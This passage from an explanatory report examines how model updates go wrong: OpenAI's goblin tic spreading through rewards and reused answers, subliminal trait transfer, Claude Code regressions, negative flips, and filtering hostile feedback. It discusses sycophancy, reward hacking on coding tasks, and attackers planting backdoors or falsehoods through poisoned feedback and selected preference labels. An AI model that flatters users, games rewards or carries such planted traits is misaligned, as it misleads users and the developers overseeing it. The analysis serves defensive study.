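OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart, and staff recognised the fault about two days after the April release was complete. In that time, Cursor could release nine versions of Composer. Cursor gets feedback sooner, usually within an hour of suggesting an edit, but it may replace each version after only a few hours. Jackson and colleagues do not report how long either of the faults they describe lasted before anyone noticed.

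A short cycle limits how much can change between two versions, and a bad version can be replaced the same day, but slow decline becomes harder to see. If each version made edits 1% less often than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but after ten days and 48 versions the rate would have fallen by 38%. The Boiling Frog attack on network monitors relied on the same weakness. Cursor's monitoring helped because it tracked the edit rate over time, so staff could see the trend.

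### Hostile users

Cursor does not appear to have published any safeguard against hostile users. Neither its write-up of live retraining nor the main text of its technical report on Composer 2 describes a limit on one account's influence or a way to detect coordinated feedback. The privacy policy, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, allows Cursor to train on what people type only in certain cases, such as when they have agreed. This protects users' privacy but would not stop an attacker, who could agree to the training.

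The size of each batch gives some protection, since one person's reactions are a tiny part of billions of tokens. It should protect against attempts to change Composer's behaviour for everyone, but would protect less against a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears in other users' code.

Meta was more open about how it handled bad feedback. Han and colleagues describe user reactions as "occasionally adversarial". They tried filtering out reactions that rewarded unsafe answers, but this made little difference, so they left hostile examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A safety reward can penalise an obviously dangerous answer but may miss a false fact or an insecure line of code.

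Fast retraining also lets attackers see results sooner. With a five-hour cycle, an attacker could test the new version the same day, change their method and try again.

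## A fault inherited by later versions: the goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI could end GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, but this remedy doesn't work once a fault has entered the training data for the next version. A harmless fault spread in this way between November 2025 and April 2026, when OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in answers on unrelated subjects. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin". Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's own report, *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

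### Finding the cause

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

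A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed ChatGPT to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned them about 78 times as often as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

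The system prompt could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common with each release. The investigators therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

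This signal applied only to training conversations with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from conversations without it. The investigators found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions with the prompt doubled from 4 to 8 per hundred responses, mentions without it might double from 0.05 to 0.1. This suggests that training on the reward made the words more likely in all conversations, because the same weights produce every response. OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test.

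### How the next version began with the habit

The reward favoured playful answers, and some of those mentioned creatures. Training made such answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A new version trained on those examples learned to mention goblins before any reward affected it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

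Reused answers can pass on a fault even if the developer discards the old weights and starts again from a base model, as OpenAI did for its 2025 ChatGPT updates.

A simplified calculation shows how slowly such a habit can fade. Suppose a model would mention goblins in 0.10% of its answers without the faulty reward, and the reward adds 0.05 to the score of those answers. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best RLHF solution multiplies their probability by about e^0.5, or 1.65. Each later version first learns to imitate example answers, 80% of them written by the previous version and 20% by people who never mention goblins, and then trains on the reward. The developer removes the faulty reward before version 4 but keeps reusing each version's answers to train the next.

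| Version | Faulty reward | Answers that mention goblins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.16% |
| 2 | yes | 0.22% |
| 3 | yes | 0.29% |
| 4 | no | 0.23% |
| 5 | no | 0.18% |
| 6 | no | 0.15% |
| 7 | no | 0.12% |

Without the reward, the habit fades only as fast as the human-written examples dilute it. Version 7 still mentions goblins more often than the original model would have. The developer could end the habit sooner by also deleting the examples that mention goblins.

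In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used small open models to study how the goblin habit spreads from one system prompt to others. When they taught Qwen3-4B the habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they used a more distinctive prompt, "Playful Mentor", the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the others. On this evidence, one round of training on a playful personality should not affect the rest of ChatGPT much.

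In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, flattery trained under one prompt spread more to other prompts when the model had first been taught to mention goblins with no system prompt. The gap in flattery between the training prompt and others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. If OpenAI's reused answers had a similar effect, they may have made later personality training spread further. The comparison is loose, though, because the models in the experiment learned by imitation and not from a reward.

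### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

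Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a patch, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's standing prompt there that forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction appeared in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people were discussing the instruction before OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

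The patch does not change the weights, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention the creatures.

OpenAI did not publish absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 1 to 2.75 mentions per million answers or per hundred. It also did not publish the size of the reward's preference for creatures or the number of goblin examples in GPT-5.5's data. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the habit came from reused answers and how much from the shared weights.

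It is also unclear whether people or a model assigned the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones suggests that human evaluators ranked the playful answers highly, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal. The goblins are another case of sincere feedback that misled training if people gave the scores, but if a model did, its instructions or its own training may have been at fault.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge how well OpenAI's repair worked.

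### Faults that a word search cannot find

The investigators could count mentions of goblins, find out which users saw them, and compare the rewards for answers with and without them. They could then search the training data for the same words. Even this search needed some judgement, because it uncovered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

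The fault would have been harder to detect if the reward had instead slightly favoured answers that agree with the user, or code with a weak security setting. No single word identifies undue agreement, so a person or another model would have to judge each answer. A model trained on similar data might share the bias and miss it. Users would also be less likely to complain about such faults than about a goblin in a recipe.

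Developers may be able to defend against a fault without knowing what it is. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, the penalty reduced cheating on programming tasks from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%. But the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it would also help preserve a fault that the starting model already had.

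### Learning a trait from filtered data

Filtering assumes that a trait disappears from the data along with its visible signs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues challenged this assumption with experiments on what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design:

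1. Take a language model and give it a system prompt saying that it loves, for example, wolves. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the prompt about wolves.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

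The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In the most successful run with the model's default system prompt, the student did so in 50.4%, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues had found the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why it should help if the two models share a base. Here is a simplified version for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

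η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖². A positive product means that the student's weights are moving in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, and this one can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompt is about. If the models started from different weights, their outputs would differ for other reasons too, and the argument would no longer hold.

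The newest experiments suggest that a shared base matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights, that differed in random initial weights, the order of training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

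| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is how much more likely the student becomes to name the teacher's favourite animal. Successive versions from one developer are much more likely to share a base than models from different companies, so the first row is the closest match for a developer that trains on its own models' answers.

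Tang and colleagues also traced part of the hidden signal to number frequencies: a biased teacher chooses some numbers slightly more often than an unbiased one. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Checking the lists one at a time would miss this bias, because it shows only in the totals across many lists.

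The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. LoRA is not essential, however, because Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the weights of Pythia. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the wording of the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the default prompt.

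The goblin habit didn't need a hidden signal to spread, because the words were in the examples. None of these experiments involved goblins, but they are relevant to the repair. After OpenAI filtered out the creature words, the remaining model-written answers may still have come from models with the habit. Those answers could in principle pass on a weak form of it, but there is no published evidence that they did.

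### Traits passed on through labels and scores

A model that only judges answers can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the lists of numbers. A judge biased towards one animal selected the better and worse list for each prompt. Training on these preference pairs made the student favour that animal more, and swapping the labels made it favour the animal less. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The method exaggerates what an ordinary judge would do, because it ranks the lists by the difference between the probabilities that a biased judge and a neutral judge assign to them.

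Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed this advantage and used the biased judge's whole score as the reward, which makes their experiment the closest parallel to the Nerdy reward. They detected a transfer in 17 of 46 valid settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

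An attacker who controls which preference labels are used in training can also give a model a trait without falsifying any of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that used a small model to select 25,000 preference pairs from a public collection of 740,000. Training on the selected pairs with DPO made several models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did.

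Examining a whole dataset at once may reveal a bias that no single example shows. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied filtered text answers that can pass a bias even to a different model family. They converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same prompts, and found the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary. When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the data, at least one of these terms was related to the bias in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When they came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

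A developer that reuses its own model's answers knows which model wrote them, but it can make the better comparison only if it has kept a version of the model from before the fault. The tests were also easier than a real developer's task would be, because every example in the test datasets came from a biased model and each dataset had only one bias.

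## Why regressions go unnoticed

Most regressions are harder to search for than mentions of goblins, and developers first learn of them from vague complaints that a model has got worse. In March and April 2026 Anthropic received many such complaints about Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files much as Composer does. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made by the company's own staff. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, so neither retraining nor hostile feedback caused the problems.

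### Three changes in seven weeks

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks. More thinking usually improves the answer, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Some users complained that Opus 4.6 on high effort thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic changed the default from high to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but staff misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company went back to a higher default.

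On 26 March Anthropic tried to make Claude Code sessions resume faster after a long break. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that each new step can build on the reasons for the previous ones. Anthropic's servers cache the conversation to avoid processing the same text again, but they clear the cache after a period of inactivity. The new code should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn of the session.

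The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about reaching usage limits too quickly. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. To counter this, staff added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

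| Dates in 2026 | Faults in service |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | lower effort |
| 26 March – 6 April | lower effort, deleted reasoning |
| 7–9 April | deleted reasoning |
| 10–15 April | none of the three |
| 16–19 April | length limit |

### Why tests and reviews missed them

The bug that deleted reasoning got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated test, and employees who used Claude Code in their own work. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An automated test that runs a task from start to finish never pauses that long, so it would not trigger the bug.

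Staff also used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An unrelated message-handling experiment, running only inside the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

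Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size. When a developer runs many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but the same fall in two models makes chance a less likely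 explanation. The earlier tests missed the regression because they did not measure what had got worse, and OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery for much the same reason.

### Complaints that looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different sessions at different times, so two people who complained in the same week might have encountered different faults, or none. Together, the reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline and did not point to a single cause.

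A bug that affects few sessions has little effect on the overall complaint rate. Suppose users normally complain about 5% of sessions, and a bug triples the complaint rate in the 2% of sessions it reaches. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. If that rate usually varies by half a point from week to week, nobody looking at it will notice the bug. Among the affected sessions alone, the rise from 5% to 15% would be obvious.

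Developers also have some reason to doubt users who say a model has got worse. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such claims often turn out to be wrong. But a developer who can't reproduce a fault may seem to be denying it. According to InfoQ, Fortune reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

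Some users had better evidence than their impressions. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that the model had started editing code sooner and with less research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely match the three causes. Logs like hers are useful because they let people compare the same behaviour before and after a given date.

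Even a large drop in quality may go unreported when no person is watching. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people who work with Claude Code directly can see and correct poor work, whereas an automated pipeline may pass it to several later tasks before anyone finds out. The user was worried about Claude Code handing some subtasks to a cheaper model, but the same would apply to any fault.

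Faults in the machinery that runs the models had confused Anthropic in a similar way half a year earlier. InfoQ (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives examples such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code.
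- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, records that the company had found the causes by 12 September, 18 days after the corrupted output began. The company then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which should catch the same fault again but would not have caught any of the three faults in 2026.

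In April 2026, Anthropic announced broader changes. More of its staff will use the exact public build, and it will run a large set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Any change that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, with a waiting period. A gradual release could have exposed the deleted reasoning, because users with and without the change would have been working at the same time. But Anthropic would still have had to compare the sessions that resumed after an hour.

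### Negative flips

Even a version that runs perfectly and scores better than the last can be worse for some users. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, of which the old version answers 800 correctly and the new one 850:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

The new version corrects 110 of the old version's mistakes and makes 60 new ones, called negative flips, so its average score rises by five points.

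Researchers express the flips as a rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides them by all the questions, which gives 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the questions that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy (here 7.5% × 0.8), so the two differ more when the old version was less accurate.

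Flips can happen even when the design and data stay the same. Yan and colleagues trained the same small image classifier twice on the same photographs, changing only the random elements of training. The two versions had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. Training can produce many different sets of weights that make about the same number of mistakes, but on different images.

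*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in BERT, an early language model from Google. When BERT's training for four text-classification tasks was repeated with new random numbers, between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test items flipped from right to wrong. On one of these tasks, a larger BERT raised accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, while 2.82% of the items flipped. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, measured flips between successive versions of newer language models, each trained for the same task.

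The table gives some of the results as both rates. Each study reports one rate, and the other can be calculated from it and the old version's accuracy.

| Update and test | Source | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips, share of all items | Flips, share of items the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained again, photographs | Yan and colleagues | −0.05 | 6.4% | 9.2% |
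| BERT to a larger BERT, matching questions | Xie and colleagues | +0.35 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, everyday reasoning | Echterhoff and colleagues | +0.2 | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, school mathematics | Sheng and Lu | +3.1 | about 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, exam questions | Sheng and Lu | −0.6 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3, hard mathematics | Sheng and Lu | +1.8 | about 5% | 55.2% |

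The last row shows how much the choice of definition can matter. The older Mistral solved only 449 of 5,000 test problems, and the newer one failed on 248 of those 449. A developer could report this as a regression on one in twenty of all the test problems, or on more than half of those the older model had solved.

A high flip rate can come from guessing rather than a lost ability. On GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions with four options each, Sheng and Lu found that 29% to 47% of the old version's correct answers flipped. But these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. If both versions guessed, three quarters of the old version's correct answers would flip.

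Chance also affects test results when a model chooses its words partly at random, as most chatbots do. If a version answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, there is a 9% chance that two runs of that same version will give a right answer followed by a wrong one. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable next token, so their models gave the same answer each time. A developer testing a live chatbot would have to ask each question several times before calling one wrong answer a regression.

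Most conversations have no single right answer, which makes flips harder to define. Echterhoff and colleagues compared dialogue summaries and counted a flip whenever the new model's summary shared fewer words with a human-written one than the old model's did. Llama 2 did worse than Llama 1 on 49% of the dialogues, although its average score was slightly higher. The 49% figure overstates the problem because it includes even trivial drops. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can annoy people who have learned to work around a model's usual mistakes.

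### Training a new version to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues tried a method they call focal distillation, which penalises the new version during training for moving away from the old one. For each training image, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two versions' raw scores. It counts six times as much for images the old version classified correctly as for the others, so the new version is freer to correct old mistakes.

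The method cut the image classifier's flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. With equal weight on all images, 3.90% flipped. Applying the penalty only to images that the old version got right left 5.25% flipped. Giving those images 21 times the weight of the others raised the flips to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%, so the developer has to tune the method carefully.

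When the old and new versions each combined the scores of 16 separately trained models, flips fell further, to 1.70%, and accuracy improved. The oddities of single models partly cancel out. But running 16 models for every request would be far too expensive for most products.

Xie and colleagues used a similar penalty for BERT, applying it only to training examples that the model currently flipped. When they moved to the larger model, the penalty reduced flips from 4.57% to 2.91%, averaged over seven tasks. When they retrained the same model with new random numbers, it reduced flips on average but increased them on two of the tasks.

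#### Averaging the weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, took a simpler approach. They continued training the old version on the enlarged data set, then averaged each weight of the result with the corresponding old weight:

final weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

Setting α to 0 gives the new version, and setting it to 1 gives the old one. The developer can try different values without retraining.

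Using a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, Schumann and colleagues increased a model's training data from 1,000 to 1,500 examples. Retraining from the original base model raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, but the answers to 3.3% of all test requests changed from right to wrong. Averaging the old and new models' weights kept accuracy at 83.4% and reduced that share to 1.4%. Averaging the old weights with those of 16 new models reduced it to 0.7% and still produced a single model.

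Averaging did not always help. When the update added a new topic to a news classifier, 3.6% of the articles flipped with averaging and 3.5% with ordinary retraining. Averaging also depends on continuing from the old weights. If the new version starts again from a base model, as OpenAI's ChatGPT updates do, its weights may end up so far from the old ones that a mixture of the two performs badly. The experiments also used a small classifier, so they provide little evidence of how averaging would affect a chatbot's long answers.

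#### Apple's compatibility adapter

Many developers adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. When a new base model is released, they train a new adapter for it, and some answers change. In MUSCLE, short for "model update strategy for compatible LLM evolution", Echterhoff and colleagues train this new adapter a second time, using the old version.

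Training checks each token the adapter predicts against the task's example answers. If the token is correct, training keeps the adapter's probabilities close to those of the ordinary new version. If it is wrong, training moves them towards those of the old version, which may have been right. The product only has to run the finished adapter and the new base model.

For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on everyday reasoning, the method cut flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, or by about 40%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which explains part of the cut, because a version that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to make new ones. Yan and colleagues suggest correcting for this by dividing the flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In the example with 1,000 questions, the new version is wrong 15% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would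 cause 120 flips among the 800 questions the old version got right. The actual number is 60, or half of that. For Apple's result, the same calculation gives 52% before and 41% after, a reduction of about a fifth. So the method makes the new version's mistakes more like the old one's, but roughly half of the 40% cut comes from better accuracy.

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, it raised flips on the same test from 3.1% to 3.3%. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 30.0% to 27.0%, probably because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems, so the newer model could learn little from it.

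All of these remedies can preserve the old version's faults, as can the penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested on the goblin habit. Echterhoff and colleagues mention this risk for biases, which they did not test. Poisoned labels would make this risk worse. If an attacker has marked a falsehood as the right answer and the old version has learned it, focal distillation will count it as a correct answer and give extra weight to preserving it.

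### Predicting which answers will flip

If flips are hard to prevent, a developer might try to recognise them as they happen. Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal could identify likely flips when the correct answer is unknown. They studied six updates of open models, mostly with seven to nine billion weights, on six tests covering multiple choice, mathematics and programming. They left the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 out of their main comparisons because Llama 3 was so much stronger.

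The simplest signal is the new version's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions, for example by how much more probability the new version gives an answer than the old one did. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 50%.

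On the exam questions, low confidence scored between 82% and 85% in the five main updates. On hard mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions more often added useful information. Sheng and Lu suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, while a program written fluently and confidently can fail because of one wrong line. But no signal worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1 on one programming test, confidence scored 42%, which is worse than guessing.

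Those scores also depend on information that a live system lacks, because Sheng and Lu calculated them only on questions that the old version had answered correctly. When they included all the exam questions, the score for confidence fell to between 59% and 63%. Low confidence then mostly points to questions that are hard for both versions, many of which the old version also got wrong.

They also tried a fallback that sends the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk to the old version. The table shows how many flips each signal caught in three cases.

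| Update and test | Comparing the two versions | Low confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | 18 of 45 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 8 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming problems | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +1.8 |

A random choice of requests would catch about 10% of the flips, so the signals carry some information. But the old version also gets some of these requests wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly. Only the Gemma update showed a clear overall gain, and that gain of 1.8 points is about three problems in a test of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, which makes the signals look better than they would in use. The programming tests had only 10 to 40 flips per update, so a few different answers could change the results. Comparing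 versions also requires running both models on the request, which adds to the cost of running the product.

Sheng and Lu present the fallback as a proof of concept, and their results don't support a stronger claim. Sending doubtful cases to a person, which they also suggest, may be more practical for high-stakes requests, where a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay.

### How many sessions it takes to see a fault

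Whether a test can detect a regression depends largely on its size. A standard approximation for comparing two success rates is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of sessions needed for each version, p is the average of the two success rates, and d is the difference between them. The formula uses a two-sided significance level of 5%, so one test in twenty gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also uses a power of 80%, so the test detects a real difference of size d four times out of five.

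Detecting a drop of three percentage points, from 70% to 67%, takes about 3,800 tasks per version (p = 0.685, d = 0.03). Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces this number, because only tasks whose result changes affect the comparison. The approximation then becomes 8 times the share of tasks that change in either direction, divided by d². If 6% change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 800 tasks are enough. With 200 tasks, a developer would miss the drop about 70% of the time. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found was of this kind, the prompt change could easily have passed a small evaluation, even one that tested the right skill.

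A fault limited to one subject is far harder to see. Suppose that one session in 10,000 concerns a particular topic, such as the tax rules of a small country, and that a new version's success rate on it falls from 90% to 40%. All other sessions still succeed 90% of the time. The overall rate falls by 50 points divided by 10,000, or 0.005 points, from 90% to 89.995%. With p at 0.9 and d at 0.00005, the number needed for each version is

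n = 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.00005² = 576 million sessions

Few A/B tests come near that size. Even one that did would probably fail, because a tiny difference between the people in the two groups could easily exceed 0.005 points.

If testers look only at the topic, d is 0.5 and p is 0.65, and the formula gives about 15 sessions for each version, which someone could run in an afternoon. Knowing where to look accounts for the entire difference of almost 40 million times.

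A developer can gain part of this advantage without knowing the topic in advance, by sorting live sessions into topics and comparing the versions on each topic. About 150,000 sessions per version would contain 15 on the tax rules. But testing 10,000 topics at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by the number of topics removes most of these false alarms but raises the requirement to about 54 sessions per topic, or 540,000 per version if the topics are equally common. That is feasible for a large product if the developer can reliably tell whether a session succeeded.

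Sorting helps only if the categories separate the faulty sessions from the rest. In Claude Code, sorting sessions by programming language would have spread the deleted reasoning thinly across every category, while sorting by idle time would have revealed it. A backdoor is the extreme case, because only the attacker knows the trigger that defines the category. For ordinary faults, users can often supply the missing information. Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the three faults by sending reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples.

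## Checking feedback before training on it

Users' reports helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code, but a developer that trains on feedback also has to decide which users to believe. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, August 2022) divides users into "helpers", who give careful feedback, and "trolls", who are careless or hostile, and compares ways of removing the trolls' feedback.

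### Scoring examples and scoring users

Ju and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages in conversations. Simulated users contributed about ten real messages each and labelled them safe or unsafe. Half the users were trolls, and an ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

To find suspicious labels, the software trains a classifier on part of the data and compares its predictions for the rest with the users' labels. An example-level filter removes every label that differs from the prediction. A user-level filter counts the mismatches for each user and, if there are too many, removes everything that user contributed.

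Counting how often each person disagrees with the classifier helps because the classifier also makes mistakes. If it recognises correct and false labels 80% of the time, a filter that judges each label separately will discard 20% of the correct labels and keep 20% of the false ones. Over ten labels, however, the classifier will disagree with a helper about twice and with an ordinary troll about seven times. Removing everyone with five or more disagreements would exclude 3% of the helpers and miss 6% of the trolls.

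Ju and colleagues also tried a score that combines the two approaches:

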